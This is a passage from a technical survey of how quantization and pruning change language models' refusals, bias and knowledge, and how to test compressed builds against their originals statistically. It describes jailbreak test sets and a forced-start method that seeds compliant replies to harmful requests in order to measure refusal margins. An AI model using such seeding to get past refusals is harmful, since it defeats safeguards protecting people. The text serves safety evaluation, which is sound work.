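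The two failures also responded differently to repair. For the 4-bit builds of Llama and Mistral, Zhou and colleagues kept the first two layers at 8 bits. For Qwen3 and Gemma 2, where the damage was more evenly spread, they protected the most vulnerable weights throughout. They also amplified the output of the layer with the most confident prediction. Together, these steps recovered 64% to 81% of the missed answers. That figure covers only questions the build had got wrong, and any small change might have corrected some of them, so the net gain is probably smaller.

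Only retraining seemed likely to fix the 2-bit builds. Rounding the first two of Llama's 32 layers to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on questions that the 4-bit build had answered correctly. The 30 intact layers could not restore the signal. When Zhou and colleagues instead kept the early layers at high precision, the signal broke down as soon as it reached the 2-bit layers.

These experiments tested models on facts, not refusals. If refusals fail in the same way at 4 bits, the refusing word should still rank near the top of the model's predictions when it complies. A tester could check this.

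### Thresholds in pruning

Pruned networks can also seem fine until they suddenly fail. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, removed the weakest connections from small networks that recognise handwritten characters, in 5,000 steps, and retrained the networks as they went. Up to 98% of the connections could go with little loss. In a four-layer network, accuracy collapsed when about 1% remained. Pesce and colleagues describe this as a phase transition, and near the critical point they fit the curve

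accuracy ∝ (p − p_c)^μ

where p is the share of connections left, p_c is the share at which the network fails and μ sets the shape of the fall. This kind of transition can be very steep, but it has no jump.

Retraining preserved much of the performance, as compensation did in Rowan's simulated brain, and performance fell quickly without it. The language models that lost half their weights in *UNICOMP* had no such retraining, so we can't use the 98% figure to judge how much they can lose. Thresholds also vary among larger image models. Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026) found in *Breaking the Compression Barrier* that one older image network failed at about 98% when they removed scattered weights and about 90% when they removed whole channels. A vision transformer, whose design is closer to a language model's, failed at about 60%. In both networks, a few layers or components accounted for most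 of the damage.

Language models seem to have less room for compression. *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression* (Han, Hu and Shen, 2026) reports compressing Llama 3.1 8B by pruning it, by skipping layers for individual tokens, or by both. With only one technique, accuracy on multiple-choice tests held up until about 20% of the computation was saved. With both, it held up until about 30% was saved, by which point the model had lost roughly a tenth of its accuracy.

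Combining the techniques also exposed a hidden weakness. A lightly pruned model scored 69.5%, only 3.3 points below the unpruned one. When token skipping cut 40% of the computation in both models, the pruned one scored 49.2% and the unpruned one 58.8%, a gap of 9.7 points. This is close to masked damage, because the loss looked small until token skipping added a second burden. But the result comes from one model and concerns capability, not safety.

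### Cliffs that come from the scoring

A steady decline can look like a collapse when the test only records whether an answer passes. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests with an average margin of 4 and noise of 1, and each round of compression lowers the margin by 1. By the earlier formula, the refusal rate starts at 99.997% and falls over five rounds to 99.9%, 97.7%, 84%, 50% and 16%. It barely changes at first and then drops sharply, even though the margin falls steadily.

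Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, found something like this when they removed layers from three language models one at a time. They measured the margin, which is the correct option's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong option, averaged over many multiple-choice questions. In the original Llama 3 8B, the margin is negative in the early layers and turns positive around layer 18 of 32. Removing layers after that point did little harm, but accuracy collapsed once the pruning reached the layers before it. The final margin had been shrinking steadily before the collapse, which came when the margin no longer rose above zero.

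Shi and colleagues interpret the collapse as a structural limit because fine-tuning partly rescued Llama after it lost 12 layers but not after it lost 13. But fine-tuning raised the margin in both cases. The second counts as a failure because the margin stayed below zero, which is again a pass-or-fail criterion. There is better evidence that particular layers matter, since the model scored 47% on a common-sense test without layer 17 and 72% without layer 19.

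The shape of the decline also depended on the measure in Han and colleagues' experiment. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady and then dropped, while performance measured by perplexity fell almost linearly after the first 10% of savings.

A tester can tell the two apart by checking whether a continuous measure breaks down along with the score. The 2-bit builds in Zhou and colleagues' experiments count as real collapses, because the right word's rank fell into the thousands and clean input no longer helped. For safety, the distinction matters more for predicting failures than for the harm they cause. A model that complies with a dangerous request does so fully, even if its margin declined smoothly, but a tester who records the margin can anticipate the failure while the refusal rate is still close to 100%.

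### Does longer training use up reserve?

Ouyang and colleagues' main finding was that models trained on more text lose more when quantized. Their full formula is

extra loss = 0.017 × D^0.53 / (N^0.23 × P^5.5)

where D is the number of tokens in the training text, N the number of weights and P the number of bits. Ten times as much training text multiplies the loss by about 3.4, while ten times as many weights cuts it by about 40%. They suggest that late in training, a model improves through tiny adjustments to its weights, which rounding then wipes out. If so, the analogy with people runs backwards: more education goes with more reserve, but more training would leave a model with less.

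Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute this explanation. They point to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. Developers usually lower it as training proceeds, so snapshots trained on more text often have a lower learning rate too. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly level over about ten trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the rate was lowered. They also trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate fell, quantization damaged them all about equally.

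Comparing two generations of Llama gives a rough check. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, Llama 2 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, which should nearly triple the loss. In the retention study, the 4-bit GPTQ builds kept 94.3% and 93.6%, respectively. At 3 bits they kept 81.6% and 67.5%, but with SpQR the gap was again under one point. The two models differ in more than their training text, so this comparison can't settle the dispute, but it suggests that the amount of training text is a poor predictor of whether 4-bit compression will seriously damage a model.

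SmolLM3 lost more performance when compressed to 3 bits after a training stage devoted to reasoning, but this loss shrank again during the fine-tuning and preference training that followed. Developers often teach refusals in those later stages, but Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured general performance, not refusals.

### Biased answers at five levels of precision

*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) is one of the most detailed studies of safety across compression levels. It measured social bias in three chat models using 12,148 questions from a test called BBQ. Each question describes two people and asks something that the text doesn't answer, such as which of them committed a crime, so the right reply is always "unknown". The models answered each question five times at each of 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. The table covers only the questions on which the 16-bit original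 never chose the stereotyped person, and gives the share on which each build chose that person at least once.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights) | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

(The abstract gives the range at 4 bits as 2.5% to 5.6%, but the lowest result is 2.2%.)

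These figures count only answers that got worse. Any disturbance to a model makes some answers better and others worse, and a question that starts with no stereotyped answers can only stay the same or get worse. The 8-bit column is a useful baseline because most of its changes are probably due to chance. The 4-bit figures are well above it, so 4-bit rounding clearly changes answers, but they don't establish that it makes a model more biased overall.

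At 3 bits, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% of the total. One can estimate from Rath and Maliakkal's other figures that newly biased answers added about 11 percentage points and improved ones took away about 4. On the questions where new bias appeared, the 3-bit builds chose the stereotyped person consistently, in roughly nine runs out of ten.

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compression makes models fall back on stereotypes from their early training. Their averages fit a simpler explanation at least as well. Between 16 bits and 3 bits, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. By subtraction, answers naming the non-stereotyped person rose from about 6% to about 13%, roughly the same increase as for answers naming the stereotyped person. The models mainly became worse at withholding unfounded answers, which is still a safety loss, but they did not favour the stereotype more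 strongly when they named someone.

The increase from 4 to 3 bits was faster than the change in dose alone would suggest. The rounding step slightly more than doubles, while the newly biased share grew 2.7-fold in Qwen, 3.2-fold in Mistral and 6.2-fold in Phi. That is an acceleration, most clearly in the smallest model, but not a breakdown like the one at 2 bits. (Refusals seem to change almost in proportion to the dose.)

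Other studies found that bias did not change in a consistent direction at 4 bits. Hua and colleagues recorded four to six times as many changed answers at 4 bits as at 8, but overall bias was as likely to fall as to rise. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) compared 50 builds at 4 bits or more with their originals on BBQ. Biased answers became less common in 26 builds, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when the text did contain the answer. The change in bias went the same way under all five wordings of the instructions in only 14 of the 50 builds. A team that tests only one wording could easily report an improvement that another wording would reverse.

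### What to expect at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

An 8-bit build that rounds only the weights is the cautious choice when memory allows, and a good baseline for judging smaller builds. Some 8-bit formats also round the numbers passed between layers, which can change the model's behavior more. Paxton and colleagues found that in one such build of SmolLM2 1.7B, biased answers fell by 15 percentage points, largely because the model answered "unknown" more often. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

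For models with about 4 billion weights or more, 4 bits is a reasonable starting point. Most capability survives, but enough individual answers change that the compressed model needs its own safety test. Smaller models call for more caution, because the smallest Qwen3 model lost about as much at 4 bits as the 4-billion-weight model did at 3 bits.

Compressing a model to 3 bits per weight is likely to change both its ability and its safety behaviour, and the compression method can determine whether the model is usable. A smaller model at higher precision is often a better way to save memory. A 14-billion-weight model at 2 bits takes 3.5 gigabytes and an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits takes 4, ignoring the small overhead for scales. But in the Qwen3 tests, the 14-billion-weight model kept only 8% of its original's lead over random guessing, while the 8-billion-weight model kept 96%.

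Common compression methods usually break a model at 2 bits, which is easy to detect by asking it a few direct questions. A refusal test is misleading for a broken model, because one that answers every request with "the" never gives dangerous instructions and so looks safe. But more specialised builds, such as the 2.51-bit R1 and the 1-bit Bonsai, can keep most of their ability.

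## Why quality scores cannot stand in for safety tests

When a team decides whether to release a model it has compressed to the level it wants, stable quality scores cannot replace safety tests. Teams may be tempted to rely on the scores because they are usually available by then.

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu and colleagues warned against using quality scores in place of safety tests. They found that compression could make a model's text less toxic and still worsen its stereotypes, so they recommended always reporting perplexity and safety together. Von Rad and colleagues later found almost no correlation between how much performance compressed models retained and how much safety they retained. But a weak correlation doesn't show how often an unsafe build would pass on quality scores alone. Measuring that requires running both kinds of test on the same builds.

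### Builds that kept their quality and refused less

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) did this for 51 combinations of model and format. The six models were Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Forty combinations were GGUF files at 2 to 16 bits, and the other 11 were 4-bit builds, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ. Kadadekar compared 45 compressed builds with six baselines, which were the 16-bit originals for four models and 8-bit copies for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

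The quality tests used 735 prompts per build, including summaries, questions, code and creative writing. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, and ROUGE-L measures how many words the two share in the same order. A third score measures coherence. The safety tests used 468 prompts: 100 plainly harmful requests, 120 jailbreaks, 50 questions that invite common falsehoods and 198 questions from the BBQ bias test. The refusal rate covers the 220 harmful requests and jailbreaks.

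Kadadekar called a build a hidden danger if its BERTScore fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this rule. The 2-bit Mistral narrowly missed it because its BERTScore fell by 2.1 points.

| Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, build | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | 93.6% | 25.5% | −68.2 |
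| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | 93.6% | 31.8% | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | 58.6% | 3.2% | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | 76.4% | 53.6% | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | 76.4% | 55.5% | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | 23.6% | 7.7% | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | 93.6% | 80.0% | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | 23.6% | 11.4% | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | 93.2% | 80.9% | −12.3 |
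| Mistral 7B, 2-bit GGUF (near miss) | −2.1 | 23.6% | 12.3% | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden dangers. The other four, all Qwen models, also refused less often, but their quality fell too, so a quality check could have detected the problem. No GGUF build with 4 bits or more was classified as a hidden danger. However, the 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B meets the rule as Kadadekar states it, because its refusal rate fell by exactly 10.0 points while its BERTScore fell by only 0.9.

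The figures in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), the working report behind the audit, show that a check allowing BERTScore to fall by 2 points would have approved 35 of the 45 builds, including nine hidden dangers. Quality scores are still useful for rejecting builds, since a build that can no longer answer ordinary questions needs no safety test. But they can't justify skipping the safety test for a build that passes. Skipping it would save little computing time anyway, because Kadadekar's safety runs took about 35 hours for all 51 combinations, or about 40 minutes each.

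### How far to trust the refusal rates

The refusal rates in the table come from a program that looks for about fifteen standard phrases. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a companion report on safety, warns that this program misses contractions such as "I can't". The program found refusals in only 24% of the baseline Mistral's replies, while a model judge found them in 91%, so the three Mistral rows are weak evidence. Compression can also change how a model words its refusals. For the 2-bit Llama 3.2 1B, the program found refusals in 37% of replies and the judge found them in 98%.

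The judge confirmed the largest losses but found that most were smaller. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell from 100% to 63% with AWQ and 56% with GPTQ. Phi-2's fell from 70% to 42%, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 100% to about 78% with either method. For two of the nine hidden dangers, the 3-bit Llama and the 2-bit Qwen, the judge found drops of only 3.6 points each, too small to meet the rule.

Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 of the replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten cases changed category. This last result is hard to reconcile with the two drops of 3.6 points unless the categories still depend on the phrase count. No human labelled the replies, so mistakes shared by both judges could have gone unnoticed.

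Software is another possible cause of the losses. The baselines ran in Ollama, whereas the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in the Transformers library. The AWQ build of Llama 3.2 1B gained 26 points on ROUGE-L, an implausibly large improvement from rounding alone. The quality tests didn't use the harmful requests from the safety tests, so the build can't have scored higher by complying with those requests instead of giving short refusals, which is Banterhearts' explanation. A difference in how the two programs formatted the prompts, for example, could have changed both the quality scores and the refusals. Running the baselines in the Transformers library would show how much of the change is due to compression.

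Until someone does this, the audit is weak evidence that AWQ and GPTQ are more dangerous than GGUF. Its result also conflicts with *UNICOMP*, in which AWQ and GPTQ builds of two somewhat larger models refused plain requests about as often as the originals. The case against substituting quality scores for safety tests is stronger, because a team would have seen the same reassuring scores whether the rounding or the software had caused the loss.

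Chance is a smaller concern than the narrow range of models and prompts tested. The largest models had only about 7 billion weights, and every prompt was a single message in English. The companion report puts the smallest loss that the test could reliably detect at 18.3 points, and five of the ten cases lost less. Those smaller losses can still be credible, because the figure describes how likely a test of this size is to detect a real loss. For example, a drop from 93% to 81% on 220 prompts is very unlikely to be chance.

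### Why a pooled correlation misleads

Kadadekar also tested whether quality and safety move together. He paired three quality scores with three safety outcomes (refusal, truthfulness and bias), using two ways of labelling replies and either scores or changes in scores, for a total of 36 pairings. For each pairing, he calculated each model's correlation across its builds. In all 36, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others.

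Pooling all the models gave a correlation of only 0.13 between BERTScore and refusals, because opposite patterns in different models largely cancelled out. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the most damaged builds lost both quality and refusals. When Llama 3.2 3B was compressed to 3 bits, its BERTScore fell by 3.9 points but its refusals, measured by the phrase count, rose by 18.6 points. In Llama 3.2 1B, the AWQ and GPTQ builds scored higher on quality but refused far less.

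A high pooled correlation can also mislead. Suppose that three builds of model A score 80, 81 and 82 for quality and refuse 95%, 90% and 85% of harmful requests. Three builds of model B score 60, 61 and 62 and refuse 70%, 65% and 60%. Across all six builds the correlation is 0.92, because model A's builds score higher and refuse more harmful requests than model B's. Yet within each model, the build with the highest quality score refuses the fewest harmful requests. Someone who chose a build of model A by its quality score would pick the least safe one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

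Chance alone could produce almost all of the 36 splits. Each model had only a handful of builds, so a few unusual ones could decide the sign of its correlation. If quality and safety were unrelated, each correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six models would have the same sign in only one pairing out of 32 on average. The splits therefore don't establish that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some models. But a dependable proxy would need a positive correlation in every model, and none of the 36 pairings met that requirement.

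### A screening index and four internal probes

Kadadekar looked for a quick way to decide which builds most need a safety test. Builds that lost refusals tended to word the remaining ones differently. Fewer of them began with the model's usual phrase, more had an opening of their own, and they were longer. The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four such changes:

index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

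The φ terms are the sizes of the changes in four features of the refusals: the share with the most common opening, the share with a unique opening, how evenly they are spread over different openings, and their average length. Kadadekar rescaled each change to run from 0 to 1 across the builds. The weights w reflect how strongly each change correlated with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 34 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Both changes contributed to the build's index of 0.43.

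With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flags all ten cases for a safety test and clears 23 of the 45 builds. But Kadadekar set the weights and the cutoff using the same builds it then sorted. He recalculated the weights 45 times, leaving out a different build each time, and got the same result. That check doesn't test the cutoff or the choice of features, and he advises recalibrating the index before using it on other models or software. Ten cases are also too few to rule out a true detection rate as low as 72%.

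A more basic problem is that the index requires the build's replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those replies can count the refusals directly. Flagging every build whose refusal rate fell by more than 11 points would catch all ten cases and clear 29 builds, six more than the index clears. Kadadekar reports that the change in refusal rate catches only eight cases, which is inconsistent with the rule that defines them. The index may also partly detect refusals that the phrase count missed, because both depend on standard wording.

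Kadadekar then looked inside the models for signs of danger, using the six originals and the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. He applied four probes:

- The uncertainty probe measured how unsure the model was about the first token of its reply. Its results were similar for the hidden dangers and the other builds.
- The refusal-direction probe compared the pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In every build this pattern stayed within about 14 degrees of the original's.
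- The calibration probe looked for changes in the model's confidence and found nothing that marked out the dangerous builds.
- The neuron probe measured the rounding error in the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They took on 1.39 times as much error as other neurons, but this was just as true of the other builds.

None of the four probes identified the dangerous builds, but the comparison was hard. The only compressed builds that did not count as hidden dangers were the four Qwen builds, which had also lost 14 to 48 points of refusals, so even a probe that detected lost refusals perfectly would have flagged them. None of the probes measured the decision margin on individual requests, so their failure is weak evidence about whether margins could give a warning.

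### Average bias can stay level while answers change

An average safety score can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues compressed ten models in five ways each and gave the 50 resulting models about 85,000 questions from 13 bias tests. They compared each answer with the original model's answer to the same question. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found significant changes in only 11.4% of the average bias scores. Yet even where the average hadn't changed significantly, up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased.

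A model's bias score can stay the same even when many of its answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 300 of 1,000 answers are biased, and compression makes 100 of those unbiased and 100 unbiased ones biased, a fifth of the answers have changed but the bias score is still 30%.

The 21% comes from a test of five-turn conversations in which a classifier, LLaMA Guard, labeled the last reply as biased or unbiased. When a student checked the classifier's results on other open-ended tests, only 64% of the flips it reported were real. Two multiple-choice tests that didn't need a classifier had flip rates of 13% to 14%, so those figures are more reliable. Some flips would occur even in a build with almost no rounding error.

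Uncertain answers flipped most often, as expected from the decision margin. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probability over the possible answers. On BBQ, 21% of the most uncertain answers changed after compression, compared with 12% of the moderately uncertain ones and 6% of the most certain. On most of the other multiple-choice tests, the most certain answers almost never changed.

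Researchers tested whether uncertainty causes answers to flip under compression by fine-tuning copies of the smallest Qwen2.5 model before rounding them to 4 bits. They trained one copy to prefer the answer "unknown", which made it more certain, and another to spread its probability more evenly. The more uncertain the model was before compression, the more of its answers flipped. This is better evidence than a correlation, though the fine-tuning may have changed more than the model's certainty.

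Some groups fared much worse than others, so a level average is less reassuring than it would be if flips were spread evenly. Across the five builds of Qwen2.5 14B, biased answers about short people became 10.3 percentage points less common, while those about Nigerians became 11.0 points more common. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, but these are among the largest changes from a long list of groups, and they rest on 64 and 40 questions, respectively. A team that cares about a particular group needs enough questions about that group to measure the change directly.

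The largest fall in bias that Hua and colleagues report (14.1 points, for short people) and the largest rise (18.6 points, for men) come from different models. The model that became more biased about men also became more biased about women, by 17.0 points, so neither group gained at the other's expense.

### Lost facts and opposite shifts

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found that opposite changes similarly cancelled out in three models of 8 to 9 billion weights, which they compressed with 11 methods. They used WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations to the stereotypical gender. In a 3-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, stereotyped choices rose by about 6 points in sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 in sentences with female ones, so the overall score hardly changed. After they removed 15% of the model's layers, the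 shifts were about +7 and −9 points.

The changes for individual occupations were much larger but less reliable. In one pruned Llama model, stereotyped choices in sentences about female secretaries fell by 53 points (confidence interval −78 to −14), while the overall score fell by only 2. Wu and colleagues picked out the largest changes from many small groups, and they acknowledge that firmer claims would have to account for that selection.

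These cases show that an average bias score can hide changes, but they are weaker evidence on whether quality scores can replace safety tests. The original Llama had a perplexity of 7.1, which rose to 9.5 in the 3-bit build, 19.4 in the build with fewer layers and 43.4 in the build from the secretaries example. A quality check would probably have raised doubts about at least the last two.

Wu and colleagues also tested factual knowledge with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. The 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama got wrong 22% of the questions that the original had answered correctly. Removing 5% of the layers raised this to 35%. Average accuracy understates such losses because a build also correctly answers some questions that the original got wrong. The GPTQ build's confidence in its new errors was typically 50% to 60%, after Wu and colleagues adjusted confidence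 to match how often answers at each level were correct. That is moderate, but it would give a user little warning.

Compressed models lost proportionally more knowledge of well-known facts than of obscure ones in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting on PopQA, and in 82 of 105 on a second test. This agrees with Chang and colleagues and counts against the finding that compression removes rare answers first. So a quality test made up of common questions would not necessarily miss most of the lost knowledge.

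### Is any of this damage masked?

Kadadekar's cases are unmeasured damage, because ordinary safety prompts revealed the lost refusals as soon as he ran them. The changed answers in the other two studies are also unmeasured damage, because researchers can find them by repeating the original model's test questions and comparing the results answer by answer or group by group.

Some of the damage in Kadadekar's refusal rates could be masked, because the rates mix plain requests with jailbreaks. By the judge's count, the original Llama 3.2 3B refused all 220 prompts and the AWQ build refused 170. If the 50 lost refusals were all on jailbreaks, the build would have passed a test of plain requests and failed only under the added burden of a jailbreak. If many were on plain requests, the damage was unmeasured rather than masked. Separate refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt would settle this.

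Hua and colleagues' uncertainty measurements show little sign of a general loss of reserve. If compression had lowered the margin on most answers, the models should have become less certain overall. Instead, the typical uncertainty and its spread across questions stayed almost the same, while the models became more certain of some answers and less certain of others. That looks more like added noise than a shared loss of margin, although noise can also make a model fail sooner under stress.

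Banterhearts suggests that the wording of refusals might change before the refusal rate falls, which would make such changes a sign of masked damage. Kadadekar's index flagged 22 builds, including at least five whose refusal rate had fallen by less than 10 points. Those builds may be false alarms, or they may still refuse but have less margin left. To find out, someone would have to put them and their originals under the same added burden and see whether the builds fail sooner.

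## Comparing a compressed model with its original

If a compressed model complies with 35% of a set of jailbreak prompts, that figure alone doesn't show whether it is less safe than the original. A team has to run both models on the same prompts, label the replies in the same way and compare them. Some labels will change even if compression has done no harm, so the team also needs to know how much the results vary by chance.

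Kaya developed a procedure for comparing a compressed model with its original and applied it to 4-bit builds of three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. The procedure can be used on larger models, but the results may not carry over to them because these three have only 3 to 4 billion weights.

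Kaya compared the models in two settings. In the free start, the model receives a jailbreak prompt and writes the whole reply itself. In the forced start, the tester supplies the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and records whether the model continues to comply or switches to refusing. The forced start brings many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where a small change in the model is easiest to see. It is used for measurement and is not a realistic attack, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly.

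### Changing only the weights

The original and the compressed model should run in the same program with the same settings, because answers can also change for reasons other than compression. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured how many do in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They gave the same 2,400 questions, under different conditions, to two models that pick one option from a fixed list. The models have 9 and 27 billion weights. The table shows how many answers changed. vLLM, like llama.cpp, is a program for running models.

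| What changed | 9-billion model | 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but llama.cpp restarted | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, but vLLM restarted | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| The program, at 16 bits | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| 16 bits to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 16 bits to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Switching the program used to run the model changed fewer answers than 8-bit rounding did, but in a study of five programs cited by Blagojevich and Sunderland, the choice of program alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Kadadekar's audit should therefore be read with caution, because it ran the originals and some of the builds in different programs. Kaya's tests of llama.cpp builds avoid this problem because the original ran in llama.cpp too.

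A single repeat may understate the noise. Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit build three times with identical settings. Two of the runs differed on 4 answers, and the third differed from each of them on 22.

### Why a single flip proves little

Kaya had each model always choose the most likely next token, which removes the randomness of ordinary sampling. Two runs of the original then gave identical text for all 100 prompts in both models checked. Kaya next used a null build, an 8-bit copy that assigned ordinary text almost the same likelihood as the original did. The table shows the forced-start results for 562 harmful requests. A positive shift means more compliance.

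| Model | 8-bit replies identical to the original's | Churn at 8 bits | Shift at 8 bits (points) | Churn at 4 bits | Shift at 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

The 8-bit builds changed 3% to 10% of the labels, but none of their shifts was distinguishable from zero. Kaya attributes the changed labels to tiny errors. In a reply that was close to the boundary, such an error changes an early token, and the rest of the reply follows from that token.

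Single flips can be misleading. The 4-bit build of Llama complied with 52 requests that the original had refused, which would look alarming on its own. But it also refused 52 that the original had complied with, so its overall compliance rate did not change.

The same cancellation happens outside safety tests. On 31,275 questions, a 4-bit build of Blagojevich and Sunderland's larger model got 436 answers wrong that the original had got right, and 430 right that the original had got wrong, a net loss of six. One of the reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested changed 2.68% of its choices but lost only 0.34 points overall. Anyone who receives a worse answer is still affected, so Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend reporting churn next to the net change.

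Churn is even less informative when models sample their words at random, as deployed models usually do. Two sampled runs of the original Llama differed on 18.9% of prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build differed on 19.4%.

### Working out a shift by hand

In the free start, Kaya gave Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit build the same 400 jailbreak prompts. The original complied with 180 of them (45.0%) and the 4-bit build with 139 (34.8%). The table sorts the prompts by how each model responded.

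| | Build complied | Build did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

Only the 67 flips provide information about any difference between the models. The churn is 67 / 400, or 16.8%, and the shift is (13 − 54) / 400, or −10.3 percentage points.

McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split this uneven. If compression had no overall effect, each of the 67 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would happen about once in two million tries.

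The size of the shift also needs an interval. With churn ψ, shift d and n prompts, the standard error is

√(ψ − d²) / √n

which here is √(0.1675 − 0.0105) / 20, or about 2.0 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from −14.1 to −6.4 points. Kaya estimated it by repeatedly resampling the prompts and got −14.0 to −6.2. The null build shifted by only −1.3 points, with an interval that included zero, so the drop at 4 bits is well outside what an almost harmless change produces.

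Using the same prompts for both models makes the test much more precise. If each model had received a different set of 400 prompts, the same rates would have given an interval from about −17 to −3.5, and matching the paired precision would have taken three times as many prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired one. A compressed model and its original usually agree more often than two unrelated models, so pairing improves precision more for them.

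The 400 prompts were also new. Kaya had first noticed the drop on 200 other prompts, where it was 14.5 points. On those 200, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B had complied 10.0 points more often than its original. On the new prompts, the increase was only 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The most striking result in a first look is often partly luck, so a team that tries many builds should hold back some prompts to test what it finds.

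### How many prompts to use

The number of prompts depends on the churn and on the smallest shift that the team wants to be able to detect. Kotawala traces the usual formula to Connor's work in 1987, and *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) gives it in this form for matched patients:

n ≈ (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size d. For a churn of 18% and a shift of 5 points, n ≈ (0.832 + 0.354)² / 0.0025, or about 560 prompts.

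| Shift to detect | Prompts needed at 10% churn | Prompts needed at 18% churn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 140 |
| 5 points | 310 | 560 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,530 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. Kaya saw how misleading a small sample can be when checking a reconstructed version of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B. On the first 150 prompts, the reconstruction shifted by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the real build, so it looked like a failed reconstruction. On all 562 prompts, the reconstruction shifted by 4.8 points and the real build by 6.2.

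Kotawala warns that people who use a calculator meant for separate groups can easily end up with half the prompts they need. In one example, three of five common formulas and tools led to 515 prompts instead of 1,028 when the user adjusted their output for pairing in a natural but wrong way.

A team rarely knows the churn in advance. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for a trial of eye surgery in children. Partway through, the researchers count how many pairs differ without looking at which treatment did better, then recalculate the sample size. This does not raise the risk of a false alarm, because the count doesn't show which treatment the differences favor. A team could do the same by running 200 prompts first. If 30 labels flip, the churn is 15% and the formula gives about 470 prompts to detect a 5-point shift.

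Models that almost never comply need a further check, because the exact version of McNemar's test cannot give a significant result with five or fewer flips. Chance alone would make all five go the same way one time in sixteen. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the mid-p version, which is slightly less strict, detects real differences more often.

### Showing that a build has not changed

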